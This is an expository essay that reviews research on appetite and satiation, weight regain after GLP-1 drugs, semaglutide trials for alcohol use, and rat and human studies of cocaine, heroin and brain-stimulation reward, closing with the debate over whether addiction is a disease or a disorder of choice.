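Most of the lost weight comes back after treatment ends. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* reports that participants in an extension of STEP 1 had lost 17.3% of their weight and regained 11.6 percentage points in the year after treatment. In SURMOUNT-4, participants lost 20.9% of their weight during 36 weeks on tirzepatide. Over the next 52 weeks, those who switched to placebo gained 14.0%, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5%. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, a systematic review covering studies up to September 2026, found the same pattern in STEP 4, where people who switched from semaglutide to placebo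 gained 6.9% in 48 weeks.

West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, pooled 37 studies of older and newer drugs. People who stopped semaglutide or tirzepatide had lost 14.7 kg on average and regained an estimated 9.9 kg in the first year. West and colleagues projected that they would return to their original weight a year and a half after stopping, based on data from only the first year. Regain was faster than after diet and exercise programmes, even when the initial loss was the same. A plausible reason is that people can keep some habits from a programme, whereas the drug's effect disappears within weeks.

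The speed of regain after treatment stops can help distinguish a settling point from a set point. If people return to their old intake, the settling-point calculation predicts that they will regain 68% of the lost weight in a year. With a set point that adds 100 kcal of appetite per lost kilogram, they would regain nearly all of it. The STEP 1 extension and the estimate by West and colleagues both give 67%, and SURMOUNT-4 gives 53%. The close match to 67% is partly luck, because the calculation ignores how long the drug takes to clear. A set point is still possible, since many people deliberately try to keep weight off, which would slow their regain.

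Patients often stop taking GLP-1 drugs. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* cites a study in which 53.6% of patients had stopped within a year and 72.2% within two. Patients who continue treatment may still regain some weight. *Physiology of Weight Regain after Weight Loss* describes patients taking various, mostly older, weight-loss drugs, half of whom regained some weight over two and a half to five and a half years of treatment.

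### Effects on drinking

Semaglutide also reduces some people's alcohol use, which suggests that its effect extends beyond fullness from food. But exenatide, an earlier drug of the same type, did not reduce heavy drinking overall in a trial with 127 patients seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder, though it appeared to help those with obesity. Only 58 patients completed that trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*.

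In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who were not trying to drink less. After two months, the semaglutide group drank less in a laboratory session with their favourite drink, although only 25 people provided data for that comparison. In daily life, the semaglutide group reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

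A later trial used higher doses and lasted 26 weeks. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, enrolled 108 people with obesity who wanted treatment for alcohol use disorder, and offered all of them cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily (at least 60 g of alcohol a day for men or 48 g for women) on about 17 days in 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and 26 on placebo. Adjusted for each group's starting level, the difference was about four days a month.

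Blood tests support the difference between the groups. Phosphatidyl ethanol, which forms in the body only after drinking, fell on semaglutide but not on placebo. Yet the placebo group reported drinking almost half as much as before, so their reports may have been too optimistic. Many participants could also have guessed their treatment. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, and five people on placebo left because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide.

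Results were less clear in a trial of semaglutide tablets, described in CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026). Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) reports that the drug did not reduce average drinks per day or craving in the laboratory, the trial's main measure. It did reduce heavy drinking days, drinks per drinking day and craving in everyday life.

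In all three semaglutide trials, people drank less on drinking days, but no trial found a clear reduction in how often they drank. A stronger satiation signal would have this effect, since it would end a bout of drinking sooner without preventing it from starting. But craving also fell, so the drug may make alcohol less attractive too. Klausen and colleagues had earlier found that exenatide reduced the response of reward-related brain areas to alcohol cues such as pictures.

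Alternatively, the drug may reduce drinking by reducing the appetite for calories, since alcohol is rich in them. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. But drinking less could itself have caused some of the weight loss, because it removes calories. The semaglutide group cut its intake by about 16 g of alcohol a day more than the comparison group, or 110 kcal. If they did not replace those calories with food, the earlier calculation attributes about 2 kg of the 9 kg difference between the groups to reduced drinking over 26 weeks.

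### Why the drugs do not reveal the cause

The food trials suggest that energy-dense, quickly eaten food weakens the satiation signal. The success of GLP-1 drugs does not confirm this, because a treatment can work without correcting the original fault. Aspirin, for example, lowers fevers that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. The drugs also act much longer than the natural hormone, so they would probably make a person eat less even if that person's satiation signals had always been normal. Weight loss on semaglutide is therefore not evidence that people with obesity produce too little GLP-1.

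Regaining weight after stopping the drug does not identify the cause either, because it would happen both to a person whose satiation signal was weak from birth and to a person with an ordinary signal who went back to the same rich, cheap food. Distinguishing these causes would require measuring people's satiation signals before they gain weight and following them for years, ideally with some of them living where such food is scarce.

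## Do addictive drugs get past satiation?

Most satiation signals for food come from the mouth, stomach and intestine. Injected drugs and electric currents delivered straight to the brain bypass all three. Rats still hold the amount of cocaine in their bodies within a fairly narrow range, though the range moves upward when they can take the drug for many hours a day. Several famous experiments nonetheless seem to show that rats with free access to cocaine or brain stimulation never have enough, as we would expect if the mouth, stomach and intestine supplied the only limit on reward.

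### Rats that stimulate their own brains

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever just to receive a brief electric current through a wire in the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed about as readily as they would for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the current itself was rewarding.

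James Olds described the first rat to use a lever in a 1956 article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints. The rat pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single free shock started it pressing again. In another test, a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours stopped where it received stimulation, halfway along a passage, and never went on to the food.

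Whether rats become satiated with electrical brain stimulation depends on where the electrode is placed. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, found that rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often pressed a lever 5,000 times an hour, compared with about 25 presses in the first hour when pressing did nothing. One rat with an electrode further forward in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session and only 1,000 times in total when given 24 hours. Olds considered this genuine satiation.

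In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during that hour, and some spent so much of it on stimulation that they starved. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had given rats both food and stimulation around the clock for weeks. Those rats pressed the stimulation lever a great deal, but they also ate, drank and slept enough to keep up their weight. Apparently, stimulation can keep rats from eating enough when they have only a short time for both, but they can still eat enough when both are always available.

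In the stopping rule, *b* seems to be close to zero for stimulation of the hypothalamus, because one burst of current does little to weaken the urge for another. Fatigue, sleep and other needs then limit the stimulation.

### Unlimited cocaine and heroin

In 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise published the best-known experiment on unlimited access to drugs. For 30 days, rats could press a lever at any hour to send cocaine or heroin into a vein.

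| | Cocaine | Heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of use | Heavy bouts with short breaks | Steady, after a gradual rise over two weeks |
| Body weight | Fell by up to 47% | Stayed near its starting level |
| Died within 30 days | 90% | 36% |

These deaths show that free access can be lethal, but not that the rats had no limit. The heroin group's intake levelled off, yet more than a third of its rats still died. The cocaine group's breaks are harder to interpret because they could reflect satiation, exhaustion or illness. Cocaine also suppresses appetite and sleep, so the weight loss does not prove that the rats valued cocaine more than food. The cages offered little else to do, which later experiments changed.

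### How rats space their doses

A trained rat usually takes several doses of cocaine in quick succession, then takes them at regular intervals, with longer waits when the doses are larger. In 1999 Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman explained this with a satiety threshold, a level of cocaine in the body above which the rat does not press the lever for more. Redish (2021) reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that the model accounts quantitatively for how pressing changes with dose.

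Let the threshold be *S* and let each dose add *u*. The level just after a dose is S + u. If the body removes half of the remaining cocaine every *h* minutes, the level falls back to *S* after

t = h × log₂(1 + u/S)

minutes, and the rat presses again. The table uses a half-life of 500 seconds, the average that *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration* assumes for rats.

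| Size of each dose | Wait | Doses per hour | Cocaine per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ of *S* | 2.7 min | 22.4 | 5.6 × *S* |
| ½ of *S* | 4.9 min | 12.3 | 6.2 × *S* |
| Equal to *S* | 8.3 min | 7.2 | 7.2 × *S* |

Quadrupling the dose raises the simulated rat's hourly intake by only 29%, because the rat waits longer between doses. Real rats behave in roughly the same way. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which rats took fewer doses as the dose rose, while their total intake varied little.

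This is a form of satiation, and the stopping rule can describe it if *n* stands for the amount still in the body instead of the amount taken. The threshold is then (*a* − *c*)/*b*. A higher threshold could therefore come from a stronger pull or a weaker satiation signal, and we cannot tell which from the spacing of doses.

There also seems to be a lower threshold of cocaine in the body, below which rats stop pressing for more. *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration* reports that when pressing no longer delivered cocaine, six rats kept pressing as the drug level fell, making an average of 333 presses before they stopped. In a separate test, each dose required more presses than the last, and the requirement reached an average of 364 presses for a dose before the same rats gave up. Researchers often treat that final requirement as a measure of how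 much a rat wants the drug. If the two numbers measure the same thing, the final requirement depends partly on how long cocaine stays in the range where the rat presses.

The two averages did not differ significantly, but a sample of six rats is too small to establish that the averages are equal. One rat gave up when each delivery required an average of 477 presses, yet pressed only 276 times after delivery stopped. Across the six rats, the average requirement at which they gave up ranged from 97 to 594 presses.

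### When access lasts for hours

Serge Ahmed and George Koob showed in 1998 that the threshold is not fixed. Rats with access to cocaine for one hour a day took a low and stable amount. Rats with six hours a day showed escalation, a rise in intake over days or weeks. They eventually took about three times as much as the one-hour group, as Keramati and colleagues describe.

Escalated rats still regulate their intake. They take fewer doses when each is larger, and their total intake stays fairly constant across dose sizes, but it is higher than before escalation. Suppose each dose equals half the original threshold. If the threshold doubles, the dose is a quarter of the new one, so the wait between doses falls from 4.9 to 2.7 minutes and the rat takes 22.4 doses an hour instead of 12.3. The rat needs more cocaine to stay at the higher level because the body removes the drug faster when there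 is more of it.

Ordinary tolerance could produce the same waits. The formula depends only on the ratio u/S, so halving the effect of each dose gives the same result as doubling the threshold. Tolerance and a higher threshold should differ at very low doses, because a tolerant rat would need a larger dose before it pressed at all, which would shift its whole dose–response curve to the right. But *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* reports that the curve moves upward after long access to opiates, cocaine or methamphetamine, which neither tolerance nor sensitisation (a growing response to the drug) can simply explain. The proposed alternative is a rise in the "hedonic set point", the level of reward the animal works to maintain.

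Brain stimulation offers a separate test of this idea. Researchers can measure the weakest current that a rat will still press for, and a rise in this threshold suggests that the brain has become less responsive to reward. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes an experiment in which the threshold rose day by day in rats with six hours of access to cocaine, but not in rats with one hour or in controls. The rise came before the increase in cocaine intake and closely tracked it. It also did not fully reverse between sessions, so each day began with a higher threshold. This order fits the idea that a loss of sensitivity drives escalation, although some other effect of long exposure could cause both the loss and the escalation.

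Escalation is at least partly reversible. When experimenters cut access from six hours a day to one, rats gradually took cocaine less often, and the decline was faster when access was cut to one hour a week. The harm involved in getting the drug also still matters. Keramati and colleagues report that pairing each infusion with an electric shock suppressed pressing within a 45-minute session, both in escalated rats and in rats with short access.

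### A reward that learning cannot cancel

The satiety threshold explains the timing of doses within a session but not why the drug gains influence over an animal's life. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that the drug gains this influence by corrupting learning. He used temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science in which an agent compares the reward it expected with the reward it received and adjusts its expectation by part of the difference, called the prediction error (δ). Dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected rewards but much less to fully predicted ones, so many researchers think dopamine carries δ.

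For a single action with an immediate natural reward *R*, the rule reduces to

δ = R − V

V ← V + ηδ

where *V* is the learned value of the action and η is the learning rate. Once *V* equals *R*, the error is zero and learning stops.

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expected. Redish therefore added a surge, written here as *s*, and made it the smallest error that a dose can produce:

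δ = max(R − V + s, s)

Redish's full rule also allows for delays and the value of later situations. The table shows a run with R = 1 and s = 0.025, the values in one of his simulations, and an arbitrary learning rate of 0.1.

| Times received | Value of natural reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

At first the drug and the natural reward are almost indistinguishable in value. After about 36 doses the drug's value passes 1, and each further dose adds 0.0025. In Redish's simulations, this growth made the drug harder to give up with repeated use. Drug use still fell when the cost rose, but only about half as steeply as the pursuit of natural rewards did.

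The endless growth depends on the "max". If δ were simply R − V + s, the value would stop rising at 1.025, and the drug would behave like a slightly larger natural reward. The growth therefore rests on the assumption that expectation can never offset the surge, which experiments need to test. Redish called unlimited growth "highly unlikely" in a real brain. When he reduced dopamine's effect by 1% with each dose, the simulations gave similar results but the values stayed finite.

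In Redish's model, the pull *a* grows from one dose to the next over a long history. The model also doesn't remove satiation within a session, because it contains no satiation signal, and Redish lists the regulation of drug levels among the phenomena he left out. A rat could learn to value cocaine more every week and still stop each time its drug level reached a threshold.

### The blocking test

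Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food normally learns little about a light added later, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. Under the model, the error should never reach zero with cocaine, so the animal should go on to learn about the light.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that rats did show blocking with cocaine. Another prediction failed in 2010, according to Redish. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, the remaining lever should keep gaining value because every dose adds to it, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction.

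The blocking result is clearer evidence against a large surge than against a small one. With the values in the table, the error is 1.025 on a first dose and 0.025 once the drug is fully expected. The animal would therefore learn about the added light roughly forty times more slowly at the start than about a new cue on its own, and researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake this for complete blocking. But if the surge is that small, the prediction that "cocaine should not show blocking" was too strong.

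*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) modified the model so that the baseline against which the brain judges rewards rises with long-term use. The higher baseline can offset the surge, and the modified model predicts blocking with cocaine.

In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues compared food with nicotine and found more support for the original prediction in a minority of rats. Every rat showed blocking with food, and most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food. Redish suggests that models like Tsibulsky and Norman's may describe ordinary drug use, while runaway valuation occurs in a vulnerable few. This fits the fact that most people who try a drug do not become addicted, but it saves the theory by applying it to fewer cases. The evidence comes from a subgroup and from nicotine rather than cocaine, and nobody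 had yet tested whether these are also the rats that will cross an electrified floor for cocaine.

Redish had already broadened his view by then. In *A unified framework for addiction*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) describe addiction as a symptom that several different faults in decision-making can produce, with excess dopamine only one of them. A person may discount the future steeply, hold false beliefs about a drug's effects, or use it out of habit. Habit cannot be the whole explanation, since someone who robs a shop to buy drugs is carrying out a plan. On this view, treatment should depend on which faults are present. In a review, *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) likewise calls for models that take more account of context and psychology.

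### Reward as the relief of a need

A second family of models builds regulation in from the start. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the fall in a drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

where the drive *D* grows with the distance between the body's state and a target. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and much less so to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable. The formula shows part of the reason. Over a series of steps the intermediate drives cancel, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to enjoy the relief. Researchers have also tried homeostatic rewards in artificial agents.

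Keramati and colleagues apply the idea to cocaine. In their model, the drug raises an internal variable toward its target. This variable may be the background level of dopamine in the striatum, a brain area. Each dose also raises the target slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it again. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The level starts at zero, each dose adds 4 units, and *D* is the square of the gap between the level and the target. The rat takes the doses so quickly that none of the drug clears between them.

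| Dose | Reward with target at 10 | Reward with target at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64 | 112 |
| 2nd | 32 | 80 |
| 3rd | 0 | 48 |
| 4th | −32 | 16 |
| 5th | −64 | −16 |

With the lower target, the animal gains nothing from further doses after the second. With the higher target, it takes four doses, and each is worth more than it was under the lower one. It still stops after the fourth, and a fifth would be unpleasant. Cocaine gets past satiation only by raising the target, and the model limits how high the target can rise.

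The model also explains why the length of access matters. In the simulations, escalation starts only when daily sessions last longer than about three hours, because 21 hours of rest can just undo the effect of three hours of cocaine. If the target changed at constant rates, it would rise seven units for each hour of access and fall one unit for each hour without the drug. A one-hour session would add 7 units, which the remaining 23 hours could easily remove. A six-hour session would add 42, but the remaining 18 hours could remove only 18. Real rats also do not escalate when sessions are shorter than some minimum length.

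A theory that lets the target move could fit almost any pattern, as the set-point theory of body weight can. Keramati and colleagues limit this freedom by using the same parameter values in all their simulations. They also report new experiments in rats that confirmed a prediction where earlier homeostatic theories had failed. Others could test their further prediction that three hours of drug access a day will not make a rat escalate its intake, but will keep intake high in a rat that has already escalated.

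Self-stimulation is harder to explain this way. Olds saw it as evidence against an older theory that reward is only the reduction of a drive, since rats worked to add excitation to the brain when nothing in the body needed correcting. A defender of the theory could reply that animals estimate how much an outcome will reduce a drive, often from its taste or smell, and that the current may trigger a false estimate. This is possible, but the false estimate would have to persist through tens of thousands of lever presses that brought no relief.

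The lower threshold for cocaine is also hard to reconcile with a homeostatic model, in which the need is greatest when no drug remains. The rats stopped pressing as their drug level fell. They may have learned that the lever no longer worked. But if the falling level itself stopped them, some of the urge for cocaine comes from the cocaine already taken, much as a free shock made Olds's sleeping rat start pressing again.

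### Wanting without liking

Both models describe what an animal works for, which may differ from what it enjoys. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, separate "wanting", the motivation to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Researchers can infer liking in rats from their facial expressions, which differ for pleasant and unpleasant tastes. Redish describes experiments in which altering dopamine changed how rats pursued rewards but not these expressions, while altering opioid signals did change the expressions. Rats with almost no dopamine will starve beside a full bowl of food, but they still lick their lips normally when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths.

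The split also appears in people. When Robert Heath let patients stimulate their own brains in the 1960s, the sites they chose most often were not always the ones they found most pleasant.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can sensitise the wanting system, so that drugs and their cues become more attractive even if the pleasure stays the same or declines. In ordinary eating, wanting and pleasure usually fall together, as they did in the lunch experiment. If wanting can grow on its own, a person may stop enjoying a drug and still feel drawn to the next dose. In the stopping rule, *a* rises, and a loss of pleasure does little to lower it. As Redish notes, his learned value also behaves more like wanting than liking.

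Most of the evidence comes from stimulants. Opioids are a harder case because they act directly on the receptors involved in pleasure. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes experiments in which earlier exposure to morphine or heroin made rats work harder for cocaine. In one, the increase was still present 14 days after the last exposure to heroin. This suggests that opioids can sensitise wanting too. But most of these experiments measured desire for a different drug, and a lasting increase in work for cocaine could also reflect the kind of raised target the homeostatic model describes.

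The brain-stimulation results also complicate the theory. After long access to cocaine, rats needed a stronger current before they would press for brain stimulation, which suggests that they wanted it less. This is consistent with the theory if sensitisation applies mainly to drugs and their cues, but then a general increase in motivation does not drive escalation.

### Can a satiation drug reduce cocaine use?

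A newer test used the weight-loss drug tirzepatide. In *Tirzepatide attenuates mesolimbic cocaine-evoked dopamine levels and reduces cocaine taking*, researchers gave it to rats that had learned to press for cocaine. At the higher of two doses, 15 rats took fewer infusions when each required five presses. In a second test, eight rats gave up sooner on tirzepatide as the number of presses required kept rising. Tirzepatide also reduced the dopamine response to cocaine in mice.

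Neither model predicts this result without an extra assumption, and the experiment was not designed to compare them. If rats regulate dopamine and tirzepatide makes each infusion raise it less, each infusion should act like a smaller dose. Rats take smaller doses more often, so they should have pressed more, but they pressed less. The homeostatic model could still be right if tirzepatide also lowers the target dopamine level. In Redish's model, a smaller dopamine surge would slow the growth of cocaine's value but would not erase the value these rats had already learned, so a sudden drop in pressing needs another cause.

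Tirzepatide may weaken cocaine's immediate appeal or strengthen a satiation signal that cocaine and food share. It might also make the rats feel ill, as similar drugs do in many people. Measuring the time between doses could help distinguish these explanations. A lower satiety threshold should lengthen the waits at every dose size. If the waits increased by the largest proportion at large doses, that would suggest something besides the threshold had changed.

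## How much does addiction depend on access and alternatives?

When a rat's cage contains little besides a drug lever, frequent pressing could mean that the drug is extremely attractive or that the rat has nothing better to do. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding a second lever that delivers something else. Most rats then choose it over cocaine.

### Cocaine or sweet water

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried both levers twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They were neither hungry nor thirsty, yet 94% preferred the saccharin. Most still preferred it when the dose of cocaine was six times larger. Eleven rats had previously had access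 to cocaine for six hours a day, and their intake had risen from about 7 to 26 mg a day. None of them preferred cocaine after ten days of choosing.

Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, pooled five years of these experiments and found that 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine. The share stayed below 15% even among the rats that had taken the most cocaine. In a separate test, the researchers raised the number of presses needed for sweet water while keeping the number for cocaine fixed. Rats were indifferent between the two when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine, and nearly all of them switched to cocaine when it took 16 times as many.

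When only one reward was available at a time, the same kind of test gave the opposite result. As each reward required more presses than the last, rats kept working about twice as long for cocaine as for sweet water. Cantin and colleagues attribute this to cocaine's stimulant effect, because the difference disappeared when they made other rats wait ten minutes after each reward. The number of presses at which a rat gives up can therefore overstate how much it values a stimulant.

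The choice test has a bias of its own. Sweet water reaches the tongue within a second or two, whereas injected cocaine takes tens of seconds to act fully on dopamine. Animals discount delayed rewards steeply, and a common formula for this is

value = A/(1 + kD)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the animal discounts. Suppose cocaine is three times as rewarding as sweet water but takes 40 seconds instead of 2, and *k* is 0.1 per second. Sweet water is then worth 0.83 and cocaine 0.60, so the rat chooses sweet water. Another 60 seconds added to both delays reduces these values to 0.14 and 0.27, and the rat should switch.

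In a later experiment, most rats did switch to cocaine when 60 seconds were added to the delay for both rewards. None of the 22 rats preferred cocaine without the added delay, but 13 of the 19 that still made enough choices to analyse preferred it with the delay. Rats may therefore choose sweet water because it acts sooner, even if cocaine is the larger reward. For people, the drug is usually the faster reward, since it acts within seconds or minutes while the benefits of a job or better health take months.

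Monkeys have also chosen cocaine over food. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes rhesus monkeys that chose cocaine almost exclusively for eight days, although they had no other source of food and lost 6 to 10% of their weight. Lenoir and colleagues note that some later monkey studies required ten times as much work for food as for cocaine. But in one study with equal conditions, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* reasonably concludes that rats have a strong drive for non-drug rewards, but that changes in the work required or the delay can offset it.

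In the stopping rule, an alternative works like an extra cost, because taking the drug means giving the alternative up. If the alternative is worth *v*, intake stops at

n = (a − c − v)/b

With *a* = 16, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0, an alternative worth *v* = 6 lowers the stopping point from 8 units to 5. If *b* is close to zero, use depends on whether *c* and *v* together exceed *a*, so a good alternative can prevent use altogether, but losing it can lead to use without limit.

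### Company as the alternative

Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats a choice between drugs and contact with another rat, instead of sweet water. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (Nader, 2021) describes the procedure, in which one lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin and the other opened a door for 60 seconds of contact with a partner. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), rats chose the partner more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

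Choosing company over the drug also affected later craving. When the researchers simply withheld methamphetamine, presses on the drug lever in a half-hour test rose from about 25 on day 1 to 38 on day 45 in females, and from 15 to 32 in males. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no significant rise. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that rats preferred company across drugs, doses and scores on tests of addiction-like behaviour, but that delaying or punishing social contact weakened this preference.

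The preference for company over drugs did not hold for alcohol in another laboratory. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) reports that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to a cagemate. In a second experiment with unfamiliar partners, all the rats preferred alcohol, even those that had lived alone for weeks and worked harder for company. Yet in the group's earlier work, only about 15% of rats chose alcohol over saccharin. Alcohol may interact with social contact in some way, or company may have been a weaker reward for this strain in this apparatus.

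A companion can also encourage drug use. Nader describes an experiment in which rats took the most cocaine when they could see a partner taking it too, and the least when their partner had none.

### Rat Park

The best-known experiments on how surroundings affect drug use are the "Rat Park" studies, which Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran at Simon Fraser University in Canada in the late 1970s. They compared rats in isolated cages with rats housed together in a large enclosure. Both groups could drink a morphine solution, and the rats housed together drank less of it. Gage and Sumnall (2018), in *Rat Park*, argue that later retellings left out the original papers' cautious conclusions. The first study was small, with 10 isolated rats and 22 housed together, and it measured intake differently in the two settings.

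A later experiment in the series, *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine* (1981), separated the effects of early and current housing. Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues raised rats in isolation or in the colony and moved half of each group to the other setting at 65 days of age. When tested about two weeks later, rats then living in the colony drank less of the morphine solution than isolated rats but no less of the solutions without morphine, so they probably weren't just drinking less of everything.

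Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*, tried twice to reproduce the difference and failed, because the isolated rats drank less morphine than those in the earlier studies. The supplier may have accidentally changed the strain of rat. Khoo (2020), in *Have we reproduced Rat Park*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that enriched housing reliably reduces opioid intake, although some studies found no effect and the original experiment's methods were unreliable by current standards.

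It is also unclear why colony rats avoided morphine. The usual explanation is that they had more rewarding things to do. But according to *"A Walk on the Wild Side" of Addiction* (2019), the original researchers thought it more likely that morphine would have disrupted the rats' social interactions while offering little benefit. In the formula, the colony would then have raised *c* rather than *v*.

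### How many users become dependent

In people, too, most users of most drugs do not become dependent. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a 2001–2002 survey of more than 43,000 US adults to estimate the risk of dependence and how many dependent people would eventually recover, meaning they would no longer meet the criteria for dependence.

| Drug | Users who ever become dependent | Dependent people who eventually recover | Time for half to recover |
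|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 68% | 84% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 23% | 91% | 14 years |
| Cocaine | 21% | 99% | 5 years |
| Cannabis | 9% | 97% | 6 years |

These are lifetime projections, so they are higher than the share of users who had already become dependent when interviewed. Cantin and colleagues cite 12 to 16% for cocaine from older surveys. The nicotine figure is particularly high partly because the survey did not count people who had tried only a few cigarettes as users. The survey had no comparable figure for heroin, but James Anthony and colleagues found in a survey from the early 1990s that 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent.

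The survey is also old. In 2020 Janni Leung and colleagues pooled more recent studies and estimated that 13% of cannabis users were dependent. Neither the survey nor the earlier heroin estimate reflects the spread of fentanyl, and household surveys miss people who have died, are in prison or are homeless, so the recovery figures are probably too optimistic, especially for cocaine.

### Heroin in Vietnam

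The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues studied about 900 American soldiers whose access to opium and heroin changed suddenly when they left Vietnam in September 1971. The researchers interviewed them 8 to 12 months after their return. According to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, 45% of veterans had used opium or heroin in Vietnam. About 20% had been addicted, judging by their own reports of heavy use and withdrawal.

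*Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that only 5% of the addicted men were addicted again in their first year at home. By a second round of interviews, three years after their return, about 12% had relapsed into addiction at some point. Nearly half had used narcotics again at least once. Many used heroin occasionally without becoming addicted again, although stories about the study often suggest that the men simply gave it up.

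Almost all the conditions that affected the soldiers' heroin use changed when they went home. In Vietnam heroin was cheap, easy to find and so pure that most men smoked it. In the United States it was diluted, expensive and usually injected, and using it risked arrest. The men also left behind the war, their boredom and the friends they had used heroin with, and returned to families and civilian jobs. The army had started testing urine before departure and kept back men who failed, so many users had already gone through withdrawal by the time they left.

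These changes happened together, so the study cannot separate their effects. It suggests that lack of access does not fully explain the men's recovery, since nearly half of those who had been addicted managed to get narcotics again. Civilians who become addicted to heroin have taken it up despite its price and the risk of arrest, whereas many of the soldiers would never have tried it in the United States. The soldiers may have recovered more often partly because they were less vulnerable to begin with.

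Access seems to affect the share of users who become addicted, as well as the number of people who try the drug. In Vietnam, 20 of every 45 users (44%) became addicted, roughly twice the 23% in the US survey. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined addiction differently and the survey counted only heroin. But if cheap heroin had merely drawn in less vulnerable people, a smaller share of users should have become addicted in Vietnam than in the US.

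### A disorder of choice or a disease of the brain?

In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman uses Robins's results and the high recovery rates to argue that addiction is a disorder of choice. Most addicted people stop by their thirties without treatment, often because of money, work or family. Heyman thinks they had been choosing what was best at each moment, although this left them worse off overall.

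A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a person used a drug on *x* of the last ten days, and that another day of use is worth 14 − *x* while a day without the drug is worth 10 − *x*. Both values fall as *x* rises because drug use harms health, work and friendships. On any given day, using is worth 4 more than abstaining, but a person who always uses ends up with days worth 4, compared with 10 for someone who never uses. If a new job or relationship adds 5 to every day without the drug, abstaining also becomes the better choice each day, however much the person has used before.

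Nora Volkow, the long-time director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, has been the most prominent defender of the view that addiction is a brain disease. She argues that repeated drug use changes the brain circuits for reward, stress and self-control, which makes an addicted person less able to resist the drug. Markus Heilig and colleagues defended a more moderate version in 2021. They argue that a condition can be a disease even if people recover from it without treatment, and that general surveys include many mild cases, while patients in clinics tend to have more severe addiction and relapse more often. Choices also depend on the brain, so evidence that addicted people choose does not rule out a brain disorder that distorts their choices.

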